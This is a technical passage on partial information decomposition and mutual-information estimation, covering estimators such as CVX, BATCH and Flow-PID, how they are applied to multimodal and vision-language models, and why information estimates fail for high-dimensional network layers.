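3. Among all joint tables that agree with these two sets of counts, find the one that leaves the most uncertainty about Y when both clusters are known. Its total information is $M$.
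4. Calculate the other three numbers from the real table and subtract.

Step 3 is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best table without getting stuck at a worse one. For the noisy copies, the solver finds the table in which the two sources' errors always coincide, so $M$ is 0.278 bits and the synergy is 0.182 bits, as in the exact calculation.

CVX can handle about 100 clusters per source and 100 labels, which makes a million cells. Clustering also discards any difference between inputs in the same cluster. If one cluster contains both open and closed doors, no later step can tell them apart.

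### The neural version

The second estimator, BATCH, avoids clusters and works directly with continuous features, although Y must still have a limited number of values.

1. Train one classifier to predict Y from A and another to predict it from B.
2. Take a batch of $m$ examples and pair every A input with every B input. For each pair and each possible label, two small networks encode the inputs, and the exponential of the dot product of their encodings becomes one cell of an $m \times m$ table for that label.
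3. Rescale the rows and columns in turn until the tables agree with the two classifiers. This is a variant of the *Sinkhorn algorithm*.
4. Adjust the small networks to lower the joint information about Y in these tables, and repeat with new batches.

The final tables give an estimate of $M$. This estimate depends on the two classifiers and on how closely the small networks approach the true minimum. It also depends on the batch size, because the tables never include pairs from different batches.

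### Tests with known answers

Both estimators gave the correct values for OR, AND and exclusive-or on two bits. Liang and colleagues also generated harder data from three random vectors of 50 numbers each, with one shared by both sources, one used only in A and one used only in B. They used fixed transformations to turn these vectors into high-dimensional inputs, and varied which vectors the label depended on across datasets.

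The table lists redundancy, information unique to A, information unique to B, and synergy, in that order. The last column comes from a later method, Flow-PID.

| Label depends on | Intended | CVX | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vector | 0.58 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.16 / 0 / 0 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0 | 0.51 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| A's private vector | 0 / 0.56 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.16 / 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.30 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.49 / 0 / 0 |
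| Both private vectors | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0.56 | 0.07 / 0 / 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.11 / 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0 / 0 / 0.30 |

In each row, CVX and BATCH both estimated the intended part to be the largest, but their estimates were only about a quarter to a half of its intended size. In the last row, BATCH estimated 0.15 bits of synergy instead of the intended 0.56 bits.

The intended values are not exact either. Liang and colleagues took the total from a bound based on the best network's accuracy, and assigned all of it to one part according to how they had built the label. BROJA can give a different split. For example, the AND of two independent bits also depends on two private inputs, yet its BROJA redundancy is 0.31 bits. Some of the redundancy in the last row may therefore be correct.

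For real data, Liang and colleagues asked three people to rate the interactions in 50 examples from each of six datasets. The raters and the estimators agreed on the largest part in four of the six. On VQA 2.0, the set of questions about photographs, the CVX estimate was 75% synergy and the raters' was 100%. The agreement supports the ranking of the parts but not their sizes in bits, because they rescaled the ratings to match the estimated total.

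### Normalizing flows and Gaussians

The search for $M$ is much easier when the variables are Gaussian (normally distributed), and Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, use this fact. They write each source as a linear function of the target plus noise:

$$A = H_A Y + n_A, \qquad B = H_B Y + n_B$$

The tables for (A, Y) and (B, Y) fix the matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ and the amount of noise in each source, so only the correlation between $n_A$ and $n_B$ remains free. Thin-PID adjusts this correlation by gradient descent until the two sources together carry as little information about Y as possible. The paper also proves that no non-Gaussian joint distribution could give a lower value, a question earlier work had left open.

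For example, suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature with independent errors, and the temperature and both errors have variance 1. Each thermometer alone supplies $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits, and the pair supplies $\tfrac12\log_2 3 = 0.792$ bits. The pair would be least informative if the errors were identical, because the second reading would then add nothing, so $M$ is 0.5 bits. This gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.292 bits of synergy. As with the noisy copies, BROJA counts the whole gain from averaging as synergy.

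Images and text are not Gaussian, so Flow-PID first transforms A, B and Y with three *normalizing flows*, which are neural networks made of invertible steps. An invertible transformation loses no information, so the mutual information and all four parts stay the same. Training makes the transformed pairs (A, Y) and (B, Y) as close to Gaussian as possible, and Thin-PID then estimates the four parts from the transformed variables.

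Thin-PID's error was below $10^{-12}$ on Gaussian data with a known answer. Zhao and colleagues tested Flow-PID on Gaussian data distorted by invertible nonlinear functions. These data meet the method's assumption exactly, because some set of flows can undo the distortion, but Flow-PID recovered only 65 to 76% of the total information. With sources of 100 and 60 dimensions, it estimated 4.34 bits of redundancy and 0.25 of synergy, while the true values were 5.71 and 0.57.

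The method also assumes a continuous target, but most multimodal benchmarks have categorical labels, and no invertible function can turn a yes/no label into a Gaussian variable. On the synthetic datasets with discrete labels, Flow-PID still came closer than BATCH to most of the intended values. On real datasets, some of its estimates are impossible. The labels in UR-FUNNY are yes/no (whether a line is humorous), so they hold at most 1 bit, but Flow-PID's parts add up to 1.45 for video and audio, 1.26 for video and text, and 1.37 for audio and text.

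These three pairs allow another check, because a source's redundant and unique information must add up to the same total whichever source it is paired with. For audio's information about humor, Flow-PID gives a total of 1.17 bits when audio is paired with video and 0.03 bits when it is paired with text. BATCH gives 0.02 bits for both pairs.

Zhao and colleagues present the larger totals as an advantage because networks exceed 75% accuracy on many datasets where BATCH finds under 0.5 bits. But on a balanced yes/no task, 75% accuracy requires only 0.19 bits. They also used each method to recommend network designs for a new dataset by finding the synthetic dataset with the most similar profile. With either method, the best recommended design reached at least 95% of the top accuracy. Since the two methods' totals differ several-fold, this success is little evidence of which totals are right.

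### Replacing densities with answer probabilities

The methods above estimate how inputs relate to labels. To study a trained vision-language model, one can instead estimate how the inputs relate to the model's own answer, using the probabilities it outputs. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) did this for 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, using four multiple-choice benchmarks. Y is the option the model chooses, and the decomposition does not use the correct answer.

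They ran each model three times per question: with both inputs, with noise in place of the image embeddings, and with noise in place of the text embeddings. The noise had the same mean and standard deviation in each dimension as the real embeddings. Each run gave a probability for every option. They replaced these with equal probabilities if the options together received less than a set share of the model's probability (0.3 by default), so that a model that did not clearly favor any option would not appear confident.

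Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use a closely related procedure and write out the terms. For the text $t$, with $\bar p(y)$ as the average of the answer probabilities under full input, the estimate is

$$\hat I(T;Y) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y p(y\mid t_i)\log\frac{p(y\mid t_i)}{\bar p(y)}$$

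The same formula with image-only or full-input probabilities gives the other two amounts. BATCH estimates $M$ from the masked answer probabilities and the average embedding of each source, and subtraction then gives the four parts.

This procedure avoids modeling the distribution of images, but the masked runs do not give true conditional probabilities. The probability of an answer given only the text should be an average over the images that might accompany that text. The procedure instead uses the model's output for a single masked input that is unlike its training data.

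The formula can also count a default answer as information. Suppose a model always answers "A" when noise replaces the image, but with full input its answers are certain and spread evenly over four letters. The text-only answer never changes, so the text alone provides no information about it. But every text-only prediction differs from the average $\bar p$ by $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the formula attributes 2 bits to the text. That is the maximum for four options, so none can be attributed to synergy, even if every full-input answer depends on the image.

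### Profiles of vision-language models

Xiu and colleagues found that the benchmarks fell into two groups. On MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, synergy made up a large share of the information. On PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, and Reefknot, which tests relations between objects, synergy was lower and language-unique information was higher. In both groups, Qwen and InternVL models generally had more synergy, and Gemma 3 and Cambrian models had more language-unique information.

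As a check, Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20 models and added two benchmarks. MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that models could answer without the image, fell into the high-synergy group. MMMU, which contains college-level questions from many subjects, fell into the other group, where language-unique information exceeded 60% of the total.

Xiu and colleagues also applied each model's output layer directly to its intermediate layers and decomposed the resulting answers. They left out two of the six models they chose because the intermediate answers were not meaningful. In the others, synergy typically appeared in the middle to late layers and rose sharply at the last one. When they retrained LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while they trained only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, then rose when the language model itself began training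 on visual instructions.

In practice, though, this four-part split mostly reduces to two parts, because redundancy and vision-unique information contribute little. Both were consistently small in Xiu and colleagues' results, and together they account for about 1% of the total in Fang and colleagues' figures for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar. This is expected, because replacing the text with noise removes the question and leaves the model no basis for choosing an answer. The confidence rule may push the image's contribution closer to zero by making uncertain answers uniform.

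If the image alone supplies no information about the answer, redundancy and vision-unique information have to be zero. $M$ then equals the information from the text alone, and

$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(V,T;Y) - I(T;Y) = I(V;Y\mid T)$$

where $V$ is the image. "Synergy" is then simply what the image adds once the question is known. It doesn't show whether the model reads one label off the picture or relates several objects to one another.

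### Conditioning on the question

Fang and colleagues' main method avoids this problem by leaving the question in place and masking only the video or only the sound. They studied models that take video, sound and text. They split the information that video and sound add to the question, $I(Y;V,A\mid T)$, where $A$ is now the sound.

Fang and colleagues applied this to three models and 5,400 questions about music videos. A third of the questions were about the sound, a third were about the picture, and a third were fusion questions meant to require both, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on fusion questions, video-unique information was 1.42, sound-unique information 0.65, synergy 0.32 and redundancy 0.004. The other two models had similar profiles. They conclude that these models do little joint processing of sight and sound.

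The estimated sizes warrant caution. The prompts offer two or four options, and a choice among four carries at most 2 bits, but the parts for fusion questions add up to between 2.01 and 2.39 bits in the three models. The near absence of redundancy is also surprising, since a violin can be identified by either sight or sound.

In an illustrative example, synergy in the late layers fell when the question changed to one that needed less fusion, while the video and sound stayed the same. This suggests that the measure responds to the task as well as to the recordings.

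### Do the profiles predict interventions?

Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. They compared this drop with synergy across the 26 models using rank correlation, where 1 means that both measures rank the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Correlation of synergy with accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.40 |

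Fang and colleagues found the same pattern with co-information, which is nearly the negative of synergy when redundancy is close to zero. Its correlation with the accuracy loss was between −0.72 and −0.85 on the three high-synergy benchmarks, but only between −0.30 and −0.38 on the others.

The high correlations support the decomposition less than they seem to. Synergy here measures how much the answers change when noise replaces the image, and the test measures how much accuracy changes when the image is missing, so a simple ablation measured in bits might predict the accuracy loss just as well. Rank correlations also don't show how many accuracy points a particular model will lose, and models from the same family are not independent cases.

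Liang and colleagues had tested a wider range of predictions on smaller networks, where each source could be informative by itself. The accuracy lost when a source was removed correlated at 0.8 with that source's unique information. Among cases with almost no unique information, the loss correlated at 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. These results fit the theory better, because synergy explained losses that unique information could not.

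Fang and colleagues' results for sound show that the link can fail badly. The information that sound adds to the video and the question is the sum of sound-unique information and synergy. The table compares this sum with the accuracy lost without sound, in percentage points.

| Model | Sound questions: information added | Accuracy lost | Fusion questions: information added | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
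| VITA-1.5 7B | 0.79 | 26.2 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.79 | 26.0 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.97 | 4.0 |

The amount of information is almost the same for both sets of questions, but the loss is 26 points on one and 2 on the other. This may be because the information concerns the model's answers, whether or not they are right. On fusion questions, the sound may change many answers but correct about as many as it makes wrong.

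Fang and colleagues found evidence that the decomposition can be useful in training. They calculated its terms for individual training examples, then gave triple weight to examples where the two inputs together made the model more certain but synergy was low, and half weight to examples dominated by language-unique information. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.3% on MMStar after fine-tuning with these weights, compared with 62.0% for equal weights and 63.0% when examples were chosen by a simple image ablation. The decomposition therefore seems to improve on ablation here, although the confidence interval for that difference goes as low as 0.2 points. The same method lowered the MMStar score of Gemma3-12B, which relied heavily on text, from 56.2% to 54.3%.

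### A method without masking

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, avoid masked runs altogether. They record a model's text, image and output embeddings during normal use, sort each into clusters, and solve the same problem as CVX with a faster algorithm that alternates between two simple updates. Their score for a source is its share of the unique information:

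$$C_A = \frac{\mathrm{Un}_A}{\mathrm{Un}_A + \mathrm{Un}_B}$$

Across four models and several benchmarks, the text's share ranged from 49 to 65%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on visual question answering, it was 59%, leaving 41% for the image. Xiu and colleagues, however, found consistently little vision-unique information. Both results can be true because the shares describe clusters of output embeddings when the question is present, while vision-unique information describes the chosen answer when the question is missing.

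The score leaves out redundancy and synergy, so it is undefined for a model that only pools exact copies or only computes exclusive-or, because both unique terms are zero and the ratio is 0/0. The same problem undermines one of the method's tests. Amit and colleagues drew two independent sources from the same Gaussian distribution and found shares of about 50% when the output was their sum or product. But the two sources relate to the output in the same way, so BROJA allows a hypothetical distribution in which they are identical, and both unique terms are zero. The 50% must therefore be a ratio of two estimation errors.

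Without intervention, the method also can't show whether the output depends on an image or only correlates with it, as the copier's output correlates with B on the noisy copies.

### Dataset, model or mask

Liang and colleagues separate the dataset from the model by computing the split once with the true labels as Y and once with a network's predictions. They found consistently higher values for the predictions, which noise in the labels can explain. On the noisy copies, the two sources carry 0.461 bits about the label but a full bit about the copier's output, because that output is A. A larger total for a network therefore doesn't mean it has found more information about the right answer.

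Even a split based on true labels describes only the examples in the dataset. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a clinical study by Choi and colleagues in which some patients' data were missing. The researchers estimated the unique diagnostic information in chest X-rays at 5% when they analyzed only the complete records, and at 1.8% after they corrected for which records were missing.

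The studies of large models estimate the split from the models' predictions, so their "high-synergy benchmarks" are benchmarks on which these models' predictions show high synergy. Comparing many models on one benchmark, and one model on many benchmarks, helps separate the model's influence from the benchmark's. The stable differences between model families suggest that part of each profile comes from the model. But these comparisons can't reveal an effect of the masking, because the studies used the same kind of mask for every model and benchmark.

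Xiu and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, as well as other ways of summarizing the embeddings. Fang and colleagues replaced the threshold with a gradual adjustment, because a sudden switch to equal probabilities in one of the three runs could by itself create unique or synergistic information. Both papers acknowledge that noise only approximates a missing source.

The averager on exact copies shows how much this approximation can affect the split. When zero replaces one source, the other still determines the output, so all the information is redundant. If the replacement is instead Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the ±1 inputs, the sign of the sum matches the remaining source only 84% of the time. Averaged over many draws of noise, each source alone supplies 0.369 bits and the pair supplies 1. The split becomes 0.369 bits of redundancy and 0.631 of synergy, although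 neither the data nor the network has changed.

Lan and colleagues gave large models an "unknown" option and found that the models can also respond very differently to noise than to a missing image. Repeating the decomposition with blank, shuffled and deleted images would show which parts of a profile stay the same when the mask changes.

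## Why information estimates fail for high-dimensional representations

Xiu, Fang and their colleagues measured information about an answer chosen from a few options. With four options, this can't exceed 2 bits. Information in a hidden layer is harder to measure because the layer can have thousands of units and hold far more information than it takes to specify an answer. Estimates for such layers go wrong in several ways, most of which produce recognizable signs.

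### Infinite information in a deterministic layer

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If inputs and activations vary continuously, an exact activation gives unlimited decimal places of information about the input, and the mutual information between them is infinite. If the inputs instead come from a finite list and the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, two different inputs almost never produce identical activations. The layer's activations then identify the input, so the mutual information equals the input's entropy in every such layer, before and after training. Amjad and Geiger (2018) concluded in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that training methods can't optimize this mutual information, because it is either infinite for almost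 all weights or flat as the weights change.

An infinite total also makes a decomposition useless. Suppose a unit outputs the mean of two independent, normally distributed sources with equal variance. Each source alone provides 0.5 bits about the output, but the pair determines it exactly and so provides infinitely many. The redundant and unique parts can't add up to more than 1 bit, so any definition that rules out negative parts assigns infinite synergy to a simple average.

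Published estimates are finite because researchers group the activations into bins or add noise to them. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) divided each unit's range of −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and counted the combinations that occurred over 4,096 equally likely inputs. Work of this kind led to the theory that networks first fit their data and then compress their inputs, and that the compression helps them generalize. But a layer that gives every input different activations always contains the full $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) repeated the calculation with smaller bins, and the estimates converged to 12 bits.

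Saxe and colleagues found in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019) that the apparent compression depended mostly on the activation function. Tanh levels off near −1 and 1, so more inputs land in the outermost bins as activations grow during training. Linear units don't level off and showed no such compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen confirmed that the choice of bins can determine whether the results support or contradict the theory.

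Binning can also make a network appear to discard a source. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent bits coded as ±1, and let a unit compute $0.75a + 0.001b$. Its four possible values are all different, so the unit holds 1 bit about each source. With 30 bins, however, 0.749 and 0.751 fall into the same bin, and the estimated information about $b$ is zero, whereas bins 0.001 wide give the correct estimate of 1 bit.

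Goldfeld and colleagues showed that binned information measures clustering, meaning how close together the activations for different inputs lie. Clustering can be worth measuring, but it should be called clustering. To get a meaningful information value, they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use. On handwritten digits, a network made on average 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but 86 with 0.2 and 2,200 with 0.5. A little noise therefore barely increased errors, and because the noise was part of the network, the information was a property of the network as it was run. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier studies, which used bins or noise only to take the measurement.

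If retraining with noise is impractical, the analyst can repeat the estimate at several bin widths or noise levels. If the estimate keeps growing as the bins shrink, it reflects the choice of bin width rather than the representation.

### Too few samples for a guarantee

Noise makes the information finite but not easy to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of units. In one of their experiments, the bound required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats. They used 4 million because adding more did not change the result.

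In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that the number of samples needed grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. If each dimension is divided into ten levels, two dimensions make 100 cells and ten make 10 billion. A reliable estimate needs many more samples than cells.

Neural estimators avoid counting cells. Many train a network to find a *lower bound*, a number that should not exceed the true information, and push it as high as possible. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on all such methods. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is a valid lower bound with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. For any $N$ of at least 50, the number it returns will then, with probability at least 0.96,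 satisfy

$$B \le 2\ln N + 5$$

in natural-log units. For a million samples, the limit is 32.6 units, or 47 bits. Guaranteeing 200 bits would take about $10^{29}$ samples.

The proof relies on the same reasoning as the birthday paradox. Imagine drawing 1,000 photographs at random and finding that they are all different. They might come from an endless supply, but they might also come from a pool of 50 million, because 1,000 draws from such a pool contain no repeats about 99% of the time. The entropy of that pool is only 25.6 bits, and nothing can share more information with a photograph than the photograph's own entropy. A bound that holds for every distribution has to hold for the pool too, so it can't go much higher. (The formula gives 27 bits for 1,000 samples.)

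This theorem restricts only what can be guaranteed about an estimate, and it matters only when the information is large. It does not hinder measuring information about labels, since a label with ten classes holds at most 3.3 bits, but it does hinder measuring how much information two sources share with each other or with a layer.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information by estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. Each entropy estimate can only be too high in expectation, but the difference between them can be too high or too low, so it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on the mutual information. In their synthetic experiments, the method did better than existing lower bounds.

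### Caps and rare events

The popular estimator InfoNCE has a stricter limit. It takes an input $x$ together with its real partner $y_1$ and $K-1$ partners from other examples, and a network learns a positive score $f$ that should be highest for the real pair. The estimate is

$$\hat I = \mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{f(x,y_1)}{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x,y_k)}\right]$$

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 K$. With 1,024 examples in a batch, the cap is 10 bits, even if the true value is 500. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives the estimator another way, by comparing each example's distribution with an average over the batch. Since that average includes the example's own distribution with weight $1/K$, the two can't differ by more than $\log_2 K$ bits.

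An InfoNCE estimate that rises by 1 bit each time the batch size $K$ doubles is following its cap of $\log K$. In a test by Abdelaleem and colleagues with batches of 128, InfoNCE followed the true value and then leveled off near 7 bits, the cap for that batch size. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise predicts that when the true information exceeds $\log K$, a powerful enough network will reach about $\log K$ within a few epochs. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes hitting the cap as likely for natural images and notes that researchers respond with larger batches or a stored memory of examples. Reaching 20 bits this way takes about a million examples per comparison.

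MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator) has no such cap, but it can be extremely unstable. It maximizes the average score of real pairs minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of mismatched pairs, and a few rare pairs can dominate the average over mismatched pairs. Suppose A has $2^{20}$, or about a million, equally likely values and Y is a copy of it. The ideal score is 20 bits for a match and minus infinity otherwise. A sample of 10,000 mismatched pairs contains an accidental match about 1% of the time. The estimate can grow without limit if the sample has no match. With one match, the logarithm term is $\log_2(2^{20}/10{,}000) = 6.7$ bits and the estimate falls to 13.3 bits.

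*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2020) proves that the variance of such estimators can, under some conditions, grow exponentially with the true information. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. A later variant, SMILE, limits the scores to a fixed range, but it overestimated in Abdelaleem and colleagues' test when the information was high.

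An upper limit on information estimates can make two sources look redundant when they supply different information. Suppose A and B each supply 20 different bits about a layer, so together they supply 40. If an estimator such as InfoNCE can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, batches of 1,024 limit its estimates for A, B and both together to 10 bits each. When all three estimates reach that limit, A and B appear to supply the same 10 bits.

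| | From A | From B | From both | Redundancy | Unique to each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values, in bits | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Capped estimates | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

No choice of definition can rescue the second row, because its three totals leave no other nonnegative split.

### Small differences between large estimates

Decompositions can be inaccurate even when every total is nearly right. Suppose two sources together supply 20.5 bits about a layer, and the smallest total that BROJA's hypothetical distributions allow is $M = 20.2$ bits. The synergy is the difference, 0.3 bits. If each estimate is within 2% of the truth, the estimated total lies between 20.09 and 20.91 bits and the estimate of $M$ between 19.80 and 20.60, so the estimated synergy can be anywhere from −0.51 to 1.11 bits.

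The unique terms have the same problem. If B alone supplies 20.0 bits, A's unique information is 20.2 − 20.0 = 0.2 bits, but errors of 2% could put the estimate anywhere from −0.60 to 1.00 bits. An analyst who replaces negative results with zero could report anything from zero to five times the correct amount.

Errors in the same direction mostly cancel. If both estimates in the first example are 2% too low, the synergy comes out at 0.29 bits. But the pair of sources has more dimensions than either source alone, so the estimate for the pair usually has a different bias.

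Choosing a target with little total information, such as the label instead of a whole layer, helps because a 2% error in 1 bit is only 0.02 bits. Another option is to estimate the difference directly, as conditional probing does by comparing two predictors' log loss on the same examples.

### When every neuron is a source

A decomposition has four terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. The number grows this quickly because a term can describe any overlap between groups of sources, such as the information neuron 1 alone shares with neurons 2 and 3 taken together. Liardi and colleagues relate this growth to the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics.

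Proca and colleagues avoided this problem by decomposing the information from two neurons at a time, but pairs can miss information that larger groups carry. For example, if the target is whether the sum of three independent, fair bits is odd, all three together give 1 bit of information about it, but any two give none, so an average over pairs would be zero.

More computing power doesn't solve the problem, because with three sources the terms can be inconsistent with the total. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, review a counterexample based on exclusive-or. Sources 1 and 2 are independent fair bits, source 3 is their exclusive-or, and the target consists of all three. Any two sources determine the target, so the target holds 2 bits.

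1. Any two of the three sources are independent, and the target is a relabeled copy of that pair. If independent sources share no redundant information about such a copy, no two single sources have any redundancy.
2. Sources 1 and 2 together determine source 3. The bit that source 3 supplies is therefore also available from the pair of 1 and 2, but not from either alone, which puts 1 bit in the term for "3, or 1 and 2 together".
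3. By symmetry, there is also 1 bit in the term for "1, or 2 and 3 together" and 1 bit in the term for "2, or 1 and 3 together".

The three terms add up to 3 bits, but the target holds only 2. Negative terms elsewhere could offset the extra bit, but then the terms would no longer be plain amounts of information. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that with three or more sources, no decomposition can keep all its terms nonnegative, assign zero redundancy to independent sources when the target is a copy of both, and stay the same when the target's values are relabeled. Any two of these properties are compatible. With two sources, BROJA has all three, which is a good reason to use only two.

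*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) proves that, under the same kind of requirements, the sum can't be repaired by leaving terms out, since no fixed selection of terms adds up to the total information for every system of three sources. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes a different summation rule, but only for three sources whose target is the sources themselves.

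For a network with two inputs, the simplest remedy is to treat all the units in each branch as one source. This keeps the number of terms at four, although each source then has many dimensions. If the units have to stay separate, an aggregate measure is safer than a full decomposition. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) splits the total information into the part that pairwise relations between sources and targets can explain and the part they can't.

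### Information that later layers can't extract

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information might not show whether a network pools, combines or discards its sources. Reversibly scrambling a layer's output leaves its mutual information unchanged, even though the following layers stop working. Amjad and Geiger point out that mutual information therefore can't capture some properties of the representation.

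The unit that computes $0.75a + 0.001b$ is a milder example. It holds a full bit about $b$, but to use that bit, the next layer has to subtract $0.75a$ and multiply the remainder by a thousand. An ordinary threshold on this unit would detect only $a$.

An information estimate has likely failed if an untrained network scores as high as the trained one. Usable information, which limits the predictor to a named family such as linear probes, better measures what later layers can extract. Variance shares avoid estimating probability densities, but they measure what changes the activations, not how much information the activations hold.

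### What recent estimators can do

Newer estimators are better than these limits might suggest when the data suit them. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbor methods, trained lower bounds such as MINE and InfoNCE, and a method based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Each kind systematically beat the others in some situations, so the methods that needed more computation were not always more accurate.

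They list four obstacles besides the number of dimensions: the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of information being estimated, calculations become numerically unstable, estimates for some problems have high variance whatever the method, and adding a small amount of noise can change the result. Sensitivity to noise is a particular concern for deterministic layers, because the information is finite only when noise is added.

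Foresti and colleagues also build tests from real images whose mutual information is known. They extend an older method that pairs different pictures of the same class. Two pictures of the same digit share exactly $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits if the ten digits are equally common, each digit can be identified from its picture, and the pictures are otherwise unrelated. Most earlier tests had known answers but did not use realistic images.

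Abdelaleem and colleagues make the strongest case that high-dimensional estimates can work. They argue that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the dependence between the sources, not on the number of measured variables. For example, two 500-channel recordings may be related only through ten hidden variables. Their protocol stops training before the estimator overfits, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data to detect bias, and gives a confidence interval. On 500-dimensional synthetic data with this kind of low-dimensional dependence, it gave reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples.

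The tests also covered a standard suite of 40 datasets, noisy digits with 784 pixels, and small color photographs with 3,072 values each. The method's ability to flag an unreliable estimate may be more useful than its accuracy, because the other methods in the comparison gave no such warning. But the 256-sample result doesn't apply to every 500-dimensional layer, because the advantage disappears if the dependence also has many dimensions. All the plotted estimators came out too low when random networks had distorted both variables, even with unlimited data and only ten dimensions.

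Two of their criticisms apply to the multimodal estimators described earlier. Normalizing flows keep the number of dimensions unchanged, so they still need as many samples as the full space requires, which may contribute to Flow-PID's errors on the synthetic data. Methods that compress each variable separately can lose the signal the variables share, and CVX similarly clusters each source without regard to the other source or the target.

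Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimate information for thousands of real neurons by making a stronger assumption: they treat each neuron's activity as independent of the others' once the stimulus is known. With 32 stimuli and 1,000 neurons, this requires estimating 32,000 firing probabilities instead of $32 \times 2^{1000}$. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, 613 neurons were enough to come within 1% of the 5 bits needed to identify one of 32 striped patterns.

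The same assumption hides the information in exclusive-or. Each of the two bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Y is, so under the model the pair supplies 0 bits of information about Y instead of 1. Li and colleagues compared the correlations the model predicts with those in the recordings and found that it failed to capture the strong correlations in a salamander's retina. Anyone looking for synergy should run the same comparison first, because the assumption can remove synergy before anything is estimated.

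### Gaussian shortcuts

Gaussian methods need only the variances and covariances of the data. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to BROJA. The number of quantities to optimize grows with the square of the number of neurons, whereas in the general problem it can grow exponentially. The method searches only Gaussian distributions, so it gives an upper limit on unique information and lower limits on redundancy and synergy. Zhao and colleagues later proved that these limits are exact when the data are Gaussian.

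Venkatesh and colleagues tested their method by combining simple, independent systems whose answers were known. The parts of independent systems should add up, so the combined answer was also known. Their method recovered it, but the minimum mutual information rule, which is correct when the target is a single number, did not.

Covariances still contain sampling error, and it doesn't average out. If a source with $d_A$ dimensions and a target with $d_Y$ dimensions are independent, the Gaussian estimate from $N$ samples is on average about

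$$\frac{d_A\,d_Y}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

instead of zero, as long as $N$ is much larger than the dimensions. With 100 dimensions per source, 10 for the target and 10,000 samples, each source appears to supply 0.07 bits and the pair 0.14. The minimum mutual information rule would turn this pure noise into 0.07 bits of redundancy and 0.07 bits of synergy.

Venkatesh and colleagues believe they were the first to raise the problem of bias in PID estimates, and they proposed and tested a correction. Such a correction addresses errors caused by limited sample size, but not those caused by applying a Gaussian method to non-Gaussian data. In exclusive-or with bits coded as ±1, for example, every pair of variables has zero covariance, so a Gaussian method estimates zero information however large the sample is.

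Gaussian variables can have synergy, mainly by cancelling noise. In one of Venkatesh and colleagues' examples, A is a signal buried in heavy noise and B is that noise alone. Neither is very informative about the signal by itself, but subtracting B from A recovers it. Venkatesh and colleagues also report close agreement with known answers on some non-Gaussian data, which is encouraging for data whose main dependencies are roughly linear.

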